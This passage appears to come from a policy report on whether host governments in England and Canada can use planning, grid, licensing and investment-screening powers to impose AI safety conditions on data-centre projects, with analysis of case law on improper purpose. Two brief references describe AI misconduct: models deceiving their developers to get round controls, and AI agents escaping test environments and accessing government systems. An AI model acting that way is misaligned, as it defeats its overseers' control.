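# Legal powers host governments hold over AI data-centre projects

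## What does an AI data centre need from the host state, and what would a safety condition require?

A data centre is a warehouse-like building that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. An AI data centre holds specialised chips that train AI models or run them for users. Outside the United States, the largest often belong to American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. The owner needs permission to build, a connection to the electricity grid and, in some cases, clearance for the investment itself. The host state, meaning the country, province or state where the facility stands, controls all of these. Host states routinely attach conditions to these consents, such as requirements on drainage or air quality. Whether they could also attach conditions on AI safety depends on the legal power being used, and largely on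 which company that power binds.

The industry measures data centres by the maximum power they can draw. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts total UK capacity at about 2 gigawatts (GW). The government thinks the country will need 6 GW by 2030. A single campus of 500 megawatts (MW), the size the government has in mind for its AI Growth Zones, would equal about a quarter of current UK capacity. One campus at Blyth in Northumberland is expected to cost £10 billion, hold up to ten data centres and employ 400 people on site.

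### Who owns the building and who controls the model

A single site may involve five parties. A landowner sells or leases the land. A site developer obtains the permissions and constructs the buildings. An operator runs the buildings, including their power and cooling. A tenant uses the computing capacity. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, decides which models to train there and who may use those models.

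The number of companies filling these roles varies. In what Clark and colleagues call an enterprise data centre, one organisation owns and operates the facility for its own purposes, so the same company has the permits and the software. In a co-location centre, a third party runs the building and rents space to customers. Hyperscale centres belong to the big cloud companies, which may use the machines themselves or sell the capacity. The buyer may be a frontier developer with no property in the country.

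A hypothetical 500 MW campus in England is the test case for every power discussed below. The local subsidiary of a US cloud company owns and operates the campus and leases it to a US frontier developer, which trains models there and also runs finished models for its customers. Later sections move the campus to other countries where the law differs.

The cloud company's English subsidiary holds the land and the permits. It can switch off the power or end the lease, but its tenant, the frontier developer, alone decides what to train, how to test a model and when to release it. The developer probably makes those decisions at an office in the United States. It can also copy a finished model to machines in another country. If the government revoked a permit, the subsidiary would lose its building, but the developer could keep running the model elsewhere.

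In principle, the state can get round this by requiring the subsidiary to write safety terms into the lease, so that the tenant is bound by contract. The subsidiary, as landlord, would then be responsible for policing its largest customer, which knows far more about the field than the subsidiary does.

A host state has a weaker hold over training than over inference, the running of trained models to answer users. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), notes that training tolerates long network delays, so a company can do it overseas, whereas many uses of inference need machines close by or under domestic control. McKinsey projections in the evidence annex to DSIT's Compute Roadmap show UK demand for AI computing rising from 1.8 GW in 2024 to as much as 13.6 GW in 2035. Inference made up 16% of demand in 2023 and could reach 57–71% by 2035. If a condition applied only to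 models trained on the English campus, the tenant could escape it by training in Texas and using England to serve British customers.

### The consents a project meets, in order

A data centre first needs land, which the cloud subsidiary buys or leases. The state has little say at this stage unless it owns the land.

Investment screening allows a government to review foreign investments and block them or attach conditions. The UK does this under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Parliament designed the Act around acquisitions of companies and assets, so it is debatable how far it applies to greenfield projects, in which a facility is built from scratch.

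The project then needs planning permission. In England the local planning authority, usually the council, decides most applications. Under national policy, it should now give substantial weight to the country's need for data centres, as Clark and colleagues report. A company can instead opt into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure, where a Secretary of State decides. Either way, the permission can carry planning conditions, which bind whoever uses the land. *AI data centres in the UK*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists contaminated ground, water conservation, energy provision, drainage and biodiversity as typical subjects. These all concern the site and its surroundings rather than what the computers inside are doing.

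The campus also needs electricity. Because grid capacity is scarce, permission to connect can take years, which makes an earlier connection date one of the most valuable things a government can offer. Ministers already bargain with earlier connection dates. Under the voluntary Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, according to Clark and colleagues, "strategic" projects that meet criteria such as environmental standards and investment in skills get help to connect sooner.

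Any licences come after that. In England, no single environmental permit covers a data centre, according to Squire Patton Boggs, and permits are required for its supporting equipment instead. Banks of standby diesel or gas generators may need a permit for their air emissions, chiefly nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and dust, and a large enough plant may fall under the UK emissions trading scheme. A site may also need an abstraction licence for its water, unless it uses mains supply.

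The final stage, operation, may last decades. Throughout, generator permits limit emissions and running hours, and planning conditions bind the land. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, so the state has a continuing interest in their resilience. In practice, a company works on several of these stages at once, because a site with planning permission is worth little without a prospect of power.

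On the English campus, the cloud subsidiary or its parent would hold all these consents, and the frontier developer might never apply for any.

### What the law already asks of frontier developers

Frontier developers do already owe safety duties in some places, under laws that attach to the model and the company that made it.

Of the laws in force, the EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, and document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. These duties have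 applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, require mitigation, fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. However, the Act regulates only models that a provider places on the EU market and leaves out research and development before that point, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Training a model at a campus in France for sale only in America would not bring it within these rules.

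California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements are that the most advanced developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*).

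New York's frontier AI law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses location in a way that a host state might copy. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so running a model in a New York data centre appears to be enough. However, the duties fall on whoever trained the model, using more than 10^26 operations, and the site operator has none. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose group revenue exceeds $500 million a year. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and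 $3 million for each later one. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The UK has nothing comparable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The gaps the committee identified include the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and any power to halt a deployment. Ministers intend to seek international agreement through the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing a dedicated law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on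 AI regulation* (2026).

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could narrow the gap sooner. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to it. Smith (2026), who criticises the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as letting ministers treat an AI developer as a critical supplier to essential services and require the developer to test its models. Much would still depend on secondary legislation and consultation with industry, which are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

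Canada's government proposed a general statute in 2022, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Parliament may have passed a successor since, which could affect the Canadian comparison.

### Three conditions to test

If the UK government wanted to use its consents for the English campus to fill some of these gaps, three conditions would cover most of what it might ask. Each would apply to any frontier model that the tenant trains or runs on the campus, so the tenant could not avoid them by training a model in Texas and then running it on the campus.

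The safety-standard condition requires the frontier developer to adopt, publish and follow a written safety framework. Under New York's list of contents, for example, the developer sets thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, says what it will do when a model crosses one, protects unreleased models against theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The requirement to follow the framework matters most, since a company could otherwise satisfy the condition just by producing a document.

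Under the testing condition, the developer must let a state institute, which in England would be the AI Security Institute, evaluate each new model before release. The institute gets access and time for the evaluation, but no veto over the release. A veto would amount to licensing AI models, which is a much larger power to derive from a building permit.

The reporting condition requires the developer to tell the host state about a serious AI incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The deadline and its starting point are taken from New York, but New York's definition of an incident is too narrow. It covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about, and a model that deceives its developer to get round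 controls in a way that increases such a risk. The committee of MPs mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. Under New York's definition, such an event would probably go unreported if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. The condition tested here therefore drops the injury requirement.

A developer that sells in Europe and works in California already does much of what the safety-standard and reporting conditions would require, so their extra cost should be modest. The testing condition would impose a new requirement, because although the EU can demand access to a model, neither it nor the American states make evaluation by a public body a routine step before release. A company therefore has more reason to fight the testing condition in court.

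### Five questions to ask of every power

A safety condition can be unlawful or expose the state to a claim for compensation. It can also be lawful but nearly useless, because it binds the wrong company or expires too early. Five questions reveal both kinds of problem.

1. Does the power reach this project at all? Some powers apply only when an investor buys an existing business, or only above a certain size.
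2. Does its purpose include AI safety? Courts can set aside a decision that uses a public power for an end its statute does not serve, a ground known as improper purpose.
3. Does it bind the party that controls the model? On the English campus that is the tenant, so a duty on the cloud subsidiary helps only if the lease passes it on. Some governments have considered a different target, with reporting duties on whoever operates a large computing cluster.
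4. Does it last after construction? Developers release new models every few months. A promise that expires when the building opens has no bearing on a model that the tenant releases five years later.
5. Does any treaty or contract forbid it? Some investment treaties restrict performance requirements, the obligations a state imposes on an investor as the price of entry or of an advantage. The state may also have signed a contract with the investor containing a stabilization clause, which shields the investor from later changes in the law or compensates it for them.

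## Can a power granted for one purpose be used to pursue AI safety?

An official who must approve some part of the English campus might require, as a condition of approval, that the tenant submit each new frontier model to the AI Security Institute before release. Even though this condition may well make the public safer, a court could strike it out for improper purpose if the Act that grants the approval power does not serve that aim.

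A company would raise that objection through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body stayed within its legal powers. The judge decides only whether this Act allows the condition, not whether the condition is wise.

### How a court works out what a power is for

Few Acts state the purpose of every power they contain, so judges often have to infer it. The leading English decision on how to do that is *Padfield v. Minister of Agriculture* (1968), a dispute about milk prices decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Dairy farmers had to sell their milk to a Milk Marketing Board, which paid different prices in eleven regions. Farmers in the south-east, whose transport costs were lowest, received 1.19 pence a gallon more than farmers in the far west and thought the gap should be about 3.5 pence. The regions elected most of the board, so the south-eastern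 farmers could not win a vote there and complained to the minister. Under the Agricultural Marketing Act 1958, a committee would investigate such a complaint "if the Minister in any case so directs". The minister refused to direct an investigation, and an official told the farmers that the minister's discretion was "unfettered".

Lord Reid disagreed, reasoning that Parliament must have meant the minister to use the discretion to promote "the policy and objects of the Act", which judges find by reading the Act as a whole. Parliament had forced farmers to sell through the board and had given them the investigation procedure as a safeguard, which the minister's refusal made useless. The minister's main reasons for refusing were that the complaint raised wide issues and that the industry should settle it internally. But the minister could amend or revoke the scheme after an investigation, so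 Parliament must have had wide issues in mind. A minister also could not avoid review by giving no reasons, since a court could infer the bad purpose from the circumstances.

A judge reviewing an AI condition would likewise read the definitions, enforcement powers and appeal rights in the Act behind the consent, and ask what problem Parliament was dealing with. If inspectors under the Act may sample exhaust gases but have no means of evaluating software, the Act is poor authority for a condition requiring AI testing.

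### When officials use one power to obtain something else

The minister in *Padfield* only declined to act, whereas a state that imposed an AI safety condition would be trying to gain something extra. Courts have struck down several attempts of that kind.

After the British government announced that the price of a television licence would rise from £12 to £18 in 1975, some people bought a licence early at the old price. The Home Office demanded the extra £6 from them and threatened to revoke their licences if they did not pay. The minister undoubtedly had the power to revoke licences, with no express limits, but in *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office* the Court of Appeal held the threat unlawful because the minister was using the power to raise money that Parliament had given the government no power to demand. The ruling was unanimous, as a peer noted in Hansard's *HL Deb 18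 December 1975 vol 366 cc1565-6* (1975).

This is the closest parallel to the testing condition. The MPs' committee found that the government has no statutory right of access to unreleased models. An official who threatens to revoke a consent unless the developer grants access is using the power of revocation to make up for that missing right. A condition attached when the consent is granted is easier to defend, because the company does not yet hold the consent and has not spent billions relying on it.

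Leicester City Council used its control of a sports ground to oppose apartheid. About a quarter of the city's residents were of Asian or African-Caribbean origin, and the council supported a Commonwealth agreement to discourage sporting contact with South Africa. When three players from the local rugby club joined an England tour there in 1984, the council barred the club from playing matches on a council recreation ground because it had neither condemned the tour nor forbidden its members to go. The Court of Appeal sided with the council in *In re Wheeler*, with one judge dissenting, but the House of Lords reversed the decision in *Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985). The club had broken no law, did not support apartheid and had sent its players a memorandum arguing against the tour. The Lords held that the council was free to persuade the club, but that taking away the ground was illegitimate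 pressure.

The council lost even though its statutory duty to promote good race relations made its motive legally relevant. Like the club, a frontier developer that declines voluntary testing breaks no British law. At the English campus, a condition on the cloud subsidiary would put pressure on it over choices that belong to its tenant, just as the council put pressure on the club over a choice that belonged to three of its members.

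The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959). Frank Roncarelli, a Jehovah's Witness, owned a Montreal restaurant that had held a liquor licence for about 34 years. He had stood bail in some 380 cases for fellow believers charged with distributing religious literature without a permit. In December 1946 the premier, Maurice Duplessis, ordered Quebec's liquor commission to cancel his licence, and it did. The statute allowed the commission to cancel any permit "at its discretion". Justice Ivan Rand wrote that there is no "absolute and untrammelled" discretion in public regulation of this sort. The commission could weigh only matters connected with the purposes of liquor licensing, and standing bail was not one of them. Canadian lawyers still invoke this opinion systematically, according to *The Legacy of Roncarelli v. Duplessis*.

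Other judges in the majority stressed a separate fault, which was that the premier had no authority to direct the independent commission the legislature had put in control of liquor licensing. The same objection would apply to a minister who told an independent energy regulator to delay a campus over AI safety.

Vancouver's council resolved not to do business with Shell until the group left South Africa. The Supreme Court of Canada quashed the resolutions by five votes to four in *Shell Canada Products Limited v. City of Vancouver* (1994). The majority held that the council was trying to influence conduct outside the city, with no identifiable benefit to its residents. So a city needs a municipal purpose even when it acts as an ordinary customer.

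In 1994 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld licence conditions that reached well beyond the licensed activity (Supreme Court of Canada, 1994). Hydro-Québec wanted licences to export electricity to New York and Vermont. The National Energy Board granted them on condition that future generating facilities successfully completed environmental assessments. The Federal Court of Appeal removed the conditions, reasoning that the board could consider only the effects of sending power across the border. The Supreme Court restored them, reasoning that if Hydro-Québec needed new facilities partly to serve the export contract, their environmental effects were related to the export.

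An AI condition falls between the two Canadian decisions. Shell's business in South Africa had nothing to do with the fuel Vancouver bought, whereas a frontier model runs in the building and on the electricity that the state is approving. That link is about as close as the one in the Hydro-Québec decision. But the board in that case was also acting under a federal order that required it to deal with unknown environmental effects, and British authorities have no equivalent instruction about frontier AI.

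Canadian courts have since become more generous to local government. *Flexing that municipal muscle* (Rust-D'Eye, 2006) traces the change to Justice Beverley McLachlin's dissent in the Shell case and lists later wins for Nanaimo, Hudson and Calgary. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *114957 Canada Ltée (Spraytech, Société d'arrosage) v. Hudson (Town)* (2001), Hudson relied on a general power over residents' welfare to restrict pesticides. Those pesticides were on the residents' own lawns, whereas a dangerous model threatens people on the other side of the world about as much as it threatens the campus's neighbours. That makes AI safety an awkward purpose for a town and a more natural one for a national government.

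### Relevance, mixed purposes and rationality

The rule against improper purpose overlaps with the rule that officials must consider what the Act makes relevant and ignore what it makes irrelevant. In practice a company would plead both, arguing that the official wanted to regulate AI, which is an improper purpose, and therefore took account of the tenant's testing record, which is an irrelevant consideration.

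Officials often have more than one aim. They might want incident reports both to protect the electricity supply and to learn about dangerous models. In *Mayor and Corporation of Westminster v. London and North-Western Railway Co* (1905), a local authority with power to build public lavatories put them under Parliament Street, with a subway that pedestrians could also use to cross the road. The railway company argued that the authority really wanted the crossing. The House of Lords ruled for the authority because it did want the lavatories and the crossing came with them. In *Jones v Swansea City Council* (1990), a dispute over the use of council-owned premises as a club, the House of Lords suggested a stricter test, which asks whether the bad purpose had a "substantial influence" on the decision, even if it was not a major reason for it.

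On that test, a paragraph about grid resilience would not make a condition lawful if officials plainly wrote it to regulate AI models. Lord Denning made the same point in *Regina v Governor of Brixton Prison, ex parte Soblen* (1963), saying that an act done "professedly for an authorised purpose", but really for another, is unlawful. Justice Rand acknowledged that it may often be impossible to prove a public body's real purpose, but Duplessis lost partly because he had openly given his reasons. Ministers who want to use building consents to control AI developers would probably announce that aim too, in a strategy or a speech, and the company's lawyers would put the announcement in evidence.

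The last test is rationality, which is usually easier for the state to pass. In *Padfield*, Lord Morris quoted the classic statement that, within the legal principles, the discretion is "an absolute one". The statement comes from a 1947 case in which a cinema unsuccessfully challenged a condition that it could open on Sundays only if it kept out children under 15. A condition that the company has no means of obeying is more vulnerable. If the official orders the cloud subsidiary to have every model tested, but the lease gives the subsidiary no right to insist on testing, the subsidiary has a good argument that the condition is irrational as well as outside the Act.

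### How far courts defer

An official has more discretion when the Act is broadly worded. Even in *Padfield*, Lord Reid accepted that once the committee had reported, the minister could decide that some other public interest outweighed the farmers' complaint, and the court could not interfere. Claims that rely on *Padfield* often fail. Dobson's *Threads of Steel* describes one from 2011, in which the housebuilder Cala Homes lost a challenge over the government's proposal to abolish regional planning strategies.

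Courts defer to governments most on national security. When the government banned trade unions at its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, in 1984, the House of Lords held that ministers, not judges, decide what security requires, but the government had to produce evidence that security was its actual reason. An AI condition would therefore be safest under a statute that mentions national security, provided the official has a security assessment of the models on file. Investment screening is the obvious candidate, though it has also been challenged in court.

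Canadian courts now start from a more deferential position than Lord Reid, who treated the meaning of an Act as always a question for the court. Since *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada decision, judges normally ask whether the official's reading of the Act was reasonable, given the Act's words and purpose and the reasons the official offered. The court also said that a phrase like "in the public interest" gives a decision-maker more flexibility than precise wording does.

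A Canadian government might instead impose AI conditions on all large data centres through a regulation, which is binding law made by ministers under an Act. Until recently regulations were very hard to overturn, because a court would strike one down only if it was "irrelevant", "extraneous" or "completely unrelated" to the purpose of its Act. This was the test in *Katz*, a 2013 case in which drug companies failed to defeat Ontario's rules on generic medicines.

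The Supreme Court of Canada replaced that threshold in *Auer v. Auer* (2024). Roland Auer, a divorced father, argued that the federal cabinet had no authority to make child support guidelines that put a greater share of costs on the paying parent. The judges ruled unanimously that the *Vavilov* reasonableness test also applies to regulations, and they upheld both the child support guidelines and, in a companion case, a property assessment guideline (Schmitz, *SCC elaborates on framework, scope for judicial review of regs*, 2024). The other principles from *Katz* can still guide courts, according to York University's *Auer v Auer* (2024). The law firm BLG (2024) calls the new test "slightly less onerous" for challengers.

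Regulations remain hard to challenge in Canada. Courts presume that a regulation is valid and leave the challenger to prove otherwise (Torys' *Reasonableness reigns* (2024)). Mondaq's *Supreme Court clarifies standard of review for challenges to subordinate legislation* explains that courts ask only whether the rule's maker reasonably interpreted the power to make it, not whether the rule is necessary or desirable. Conifex, a timber company, lost a broadly similar challenge to British Columbia's limits on electricity for cryptocurrency mining. A Canadian government would therefore do better to make a general regulation than to write AI terms into one company's permit, because courts would presume the regulation valid and a rule for the whole industry looks less like the punishment of Frank Roncarelli.

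### Does "the public interest" include AI safety?

If an Act lets a national regulator attach whatever conditions it considers to be in the public interest, the argument for including AI safety starts with that wording. Legislatures choose broad terms because they cannot foresee every hazard, and British judges routinely apply old Acts to technology that did not exist when Parliament passed them. The hazard is also connected to what the regulator is approving, as the power stations were in the Hydro-Québec case. AI agents have already broken out of test environments and entered government systems. If a model on the campus could attack the network that supplies it, an energy regulator would struggle to call that risk irrelevant. Safety conditions would also place only a modest burden on developers that already publish safety frameworks and report incidents under Californian and European law.

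The company would reply that a legislature has to say so when it wants to create a burdensome new duty. The United States has a formal version of this argument, the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. British and Canadian courts have no such general rule, but they require clear words for taxes, which is part of why the Home Office lost over television licences. British courts also require clear words for interference with fundamental rights. A developer that wants to keep an unreleased model secret has a weaker claim to that protection.

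However, Lord Reid's method leads to a similar conclusion. A legislature that wanted a testing regime would normally settle who does the testing, what access they get, how they protect trade secrets and where a developer can appeal. If an energy Act contains none of that, Parliament was probably not thinking of AI models. The developer's lawyers would add that ministers have put off a dedicated AI law until they have sought international agreement, and have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would reach AI developers. They would argue that ministers would not need the amendment if they already had the power. Later bills are weak evidence of what an earlier Act means, but the government would still find the argument uncomfortable.

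The company's reply looks stronger against the testing and safety-standard conditions. Both would rely on general words in an Act about something else to regulate how a developer builds and releases its products everywhere. A narrow reporting condition has better prospects. A regulator responsible for electricity supply could plausibly require the campus to report any AI incident that threatens the supply. That requirement would be much narrower than the 72-hour condition set out earlier, which would also cover the theft of a model even if the electricity supply was unaffected.

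### Amending the Act

Parliament could remove most of this doubt by passing an Act that lets a named authority attach conditions "for the purpose of reducing risks from AI models trained or run at the site". An official who attached such conditions would be pursuing the Act's own purpose, so the arguments from *Padfield* and *Congreve* would mostly no longer apply.

Less explicit changes to a statute can also help. In the Hydro-Québec case, the National Energy Board originally had to satisfy itself about Canada's own need for the electricity and the fairness of the price. Parliament deleted both tests after the hearings but before the decision, leaving the board to consider whatever it thought relevant. Even under an express power, an official must act rationally and follow a fair procedure. A Canadian court can also strike down the statute itself if it breaches the Charter of Rights, or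 if the province or the federal Parliament has legislated on a subject that belongs to the other.

Ministers cannot use policy guidance to override the purposes set by an Act. In the 1970s the British government issued guidance to the Civil Aviation Authority that would have ended Laker Airways' plan for a cheap transatlantic service, Skytrain, which the authority had already licensed. In a 1976 judgment, available on BAILII, the Court of Appeal held the guidance unlawful because it contradicted the objectives Parliament had set in the Civil Aviation Act 1971. Guidance telling planning or energy officials to consider AI safety could be challenged on the same ground, unless the Act behind it already allowed them to consider the subject.

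### What a court can order, and how long it takes

The usual remedy is to quash the decision and send it back. In *Padfield* the House of Lords told the minister to consider the complaint again, according to law. Hansard's *HC Deb 22 February 1968 vol 759 c182W* (1968) records that the minister told the Commons eight days after the judgment that the committee would investigate. A government that loses this way can sometimes make the same decision again for lawful reasons.

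A court can also strike out the condition and leave the consent standing, as the Federal Court of Appeal did for Hydro-Québec before the Supreme Court reversed its decision. This is the worst outcome for a host state, because the company keeps its approval without any safety obligation. But if the court finds that the official would not have granted the consent without the condition, the whole consent may fall, which is a serious risk for a company with a half-built campus.

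Compensation for misuse of a power is rare. The court ordered Duplessis to pay Roncarelli $33,123.53 personally, but Duplessis had acted with no legal authority. In *Jones v Swansea City Council*, Lord Lowry thought that a claimant could sue a council for misfeasance in public office. That claim requires bad faith, so an official who honestly misreads an Act is unlikely to owe anything.

The older cases give some idea of how long a determined litigant can keep a dispute going.

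| Case | Dispute began | Final judgment | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wheeler* | Tour in 1984 | July 1985 | Just over 1 year |
| *Padfield* | Minister's refusal, March 1965 | February 1968 | 3 years |
| *Shell Canada* | Evidence filed by October 1989 | February 1994 | At least 4 years |
| *Roncarelli* | Claim issued, June 1947 | January 1959 | 11½ years |

All four cases went to the highest court, but most challenges end sooner. The deadlines for bringing a challenge are short. In England, a claimant must normally act promptly and within three months, or within six weeks for a planning decision. A challenge to a Canadian federal decision must normally begin within 30 days. If nobody sues in time, a legally doubtful condition will usually stand.

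The company can keep building while a claim is before the court, unless the court orders a pause, but lenders may hesitate to finance a campus whose consent is in dispute. This risk gives the host state some practical leverage. A developer that needs the computing capacity next year may accept a questionable reporting duty rather than spend three years proving that the official had no power to impose it.

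## Can planning permission require AI safety measures?

One large advantage of using planning conditions to impose AI safety duties is that they bind whoever uses the land, which at the English campus includes both the frontier developer and the cloud subsidiary. Every new campus needs planning consent, and the conditions last as long as the use they regulate. But planning law exists to control land use, and English courts strictly limit conditions to that purpose.

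### Two routes to consent in England

Until January 2026, a company that wanted to build a data centre of any size had to apply to the local planning authority under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The authority weighs the application against its development plan and any other "material consideration", and may attach any conditions it thinks fit. If the authority refuses permission, the company can appeal to the Secretary of State, who can also take over an application from the authority and decide it.

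New regulations then allowed a company to ask the Secretary of State to direct, under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008, that its data-centre project is nationally significant. If the Secretary of State does so, the company applies for a development consent order, a single instrument that can cover planning permission, highway works and compulsory purchase. The regulations set no minimum size and leave the Secretary of State to judge national significance, according to Forsters' *Data centres formally brought into the NSIP regime*.

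One such judgment appears in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Direction by the Secretary of State for Housing, Communities and Local Government* of 16 March 2026. It requires a campus on the Wapseys Wood landfill site in Buckinghamshire to use the national route. The campus would have up to three buildings and a computing load of about 300 MW. The reasons were its likely economic impact, its importance for growth, its effects beyond one council's area and its link to an energy centre that also needs a development consent order, and none of them concerns who will use the computers or what they will be used for.

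### The tests for conditions and obligations

The leading case on planning conditions is *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980). A company had permission to store synthetic rubber in two old aircraft hangars, on condition that it removed the hangars by the end of 1972. The House of Lords agreed that the condition was void, because demolishing the buildings had too little to do with the change of use that the council had approved. A lawful condition must:

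1. serve a planning purpose and not an ulterior one, however desirable that may be;
2. fairly and reasonably relate to the development permitted;
3. not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it.

National planning policy is stricter than the law. Under the policy, councils should keep conditions to a minimum and impose them only where they are necessary, relevant to planning, relevant to the development, enforceable, precise and reasonable in all other respects. A condition that fails one of these six tests may still be lawful, but the company can appeal against it, and the Secretary of State will normally apply the policy and remove the condition.

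A council can also negotiate a planning obligation under section 106 of the 1990 Act. This is a binding promise by someone with an interest in the land, and it passes to later owners. Under regulation 122 of the Community Infrastructure Levy Regulations 2010, the promise can count as a reason for granting permission only if it is:

- necessary to make the development acceptable in planning terms;
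- directly related to the development;
- fairly and reasonably related to it in scale and kind.

Section 106 also requires the promise to do one of four things: restrict how the owner develops or uses the land, require particular activities on it, require a particular use of it, or require payments to the authority. In 2013 the High Court held that a promise not to apply for residents' parking permits in Westminster did none of these. A promise to send incident reports to the AI Security Institute looks similar, since it concerns what a company tells the government, not what it does with the land. Whoever signs must also have an interest in the land. The tenant of the English campus could sign because it has a lease, but an AI developer that only rents computing time from a cloud company has no such interest.

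### Why public benefit is not enough

The Supreme Court applied the *Newbury* tests to a proposed community donation in *R (on the application of Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd* (2019). A company proposed a wind turbine on a farm in Gloucestershire. A community benefit society would run it and give 4% of the turnover to a local fund every year for 25 years. The council counted the donation in the scheme's favour and, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, wrote the community arrangements into a condition. Peter Wright, a local objector, sought judicial review and won.

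Lord Sales, with whom the other four justices agreed, held that a consideration is material only if it serves a planning purpose, and that a planning purpose must relate to the character of the use of the land (Lowe and Dehon, 2019, *Heads up on 'material considerations'*). The donation did not change how anyone would use the farm. The company was offering it as "a general inducement" to grant permission (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*). The court also declined to widen the meaning of "material consideration" to match government policy in favour of community benefits. A minister therefore cannot make AI safety a planning purpose just by publishing a policy that calls it one.

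If the frontier developer volunteered for testing to help the campus get permission, *Wright* would also bar the council from giving that offer any weight unless it related to the use of the land. If the council gave weight to an unrelated offer, a neighbour who disliked the campus could ask a court to quash the permission, even if the council, the cloud subsidiary and the tenant were all content. The government's voluntary Data Centre Covenant avoids this difficulty to the extent that its rewards, such as earlier grid connections, lie outside the planning decision.

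### The three conditions on the English campus

The table applies the *Newbury* and policy tests to the three conditions, assuming the council attaches those conditions to an ordinary planning permission. It merges overlapping tests.

| Test | Safety-standard condition | Testing condition | Reporting condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning purpose | Fails: regulates how a company manages its models | Fails: regulates the release of a product | Fails, unless confined to incidents that affect the site or its surroundings |
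| Related to the development | Weak: a safety framework covers the whole company | Arguable: the model trains or runs on site | Arguable, for the same reason |
| Necessary | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails, unless confined as above |
| Precise | Difficult: "follow" a framework is open to dispute | Achievable, if the condition defines a model and an evaluation | Achievable, if the condition defines an incident |
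| Enforceable | Partly: a council can check publication but hardly compliance | Yes: the institute can confirm that it has tested a model | Partly: a council may never learn of an unreported incident |
| Reasonable | Probably passes | Doubtful: the institute has no duty to test on time | Probably passes |

The regulation 122 tests give much the same results for a planning obligation. A safety framework does not make the campus more acceptable "in planning terms", and a promise about models the developer trains in Texas is not directly related to a building in England.

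The testing condition might also be unworkable. A council would probably write it as a ban on running any new model until the AI Security Institute has evaluated it. Planning lawyers call this a Grampian condition, after a 1984 House of Lords case. Councils can lawfully make a development wait for something outside the applicant's control, but national guidance says they should not do so where there is no prospect of it happening in time. The condition would work only if the institute had enough staff and an agreement with the council.

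### A sample condition

The reporting condition has the best chance of the three. A council might word it like this:

> Anyone who uses the site to train or run a frontier AI model shall report any serious AI incident involving that model to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened.

The condition could meet some of the tests. The council could make the wording precise with definitions, such as New York's computing threshold for a frontier model. The duty to report incidents is reasonable, since the developer probably has to report them elsewhere already. It falls directly on the tenant, so it applies whatever the lease says. If the council finds a breach, it can serve a notice requiring compliance, and ignoring that notice is an offence.

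A condition requiring AI safety measures fails the test of planning purpose because the harm it addresses, such as the theft of a model, does not affect traffic, noise, emissions or the building's appearance. Councils usually class data centres as storage, like warehouses, so a hall that switches from hosting email to training frontier models has probably not changed its use. The condition is hard to justify as necessary for the same reason. Under planning guidance, a condition is necessary only if the council would have to refuse permission without it, and a council that would approve an identical building for ordinary cloud services could hardly claim that.

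As with a reporting duty imposed by an energy regulator, a narrower condition might survive a legal challenge. It could require the company to tell the council about any incident in which an AI model interferes with the site's electricity supply, cooling, fire protection or standby generators, rather than "any serious AI incident". Neighbours plainly have an interest in fires and diesel generators that start without warning. The company might still object that fire and workplace safety law already deals with these risks, but a court would be unlikely to find an ulterior purpose. However, the condition would miss most of what worries governments about frontier AI, including any incident during which the campus ran normally.

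### Could the danger itself be a planning matter?

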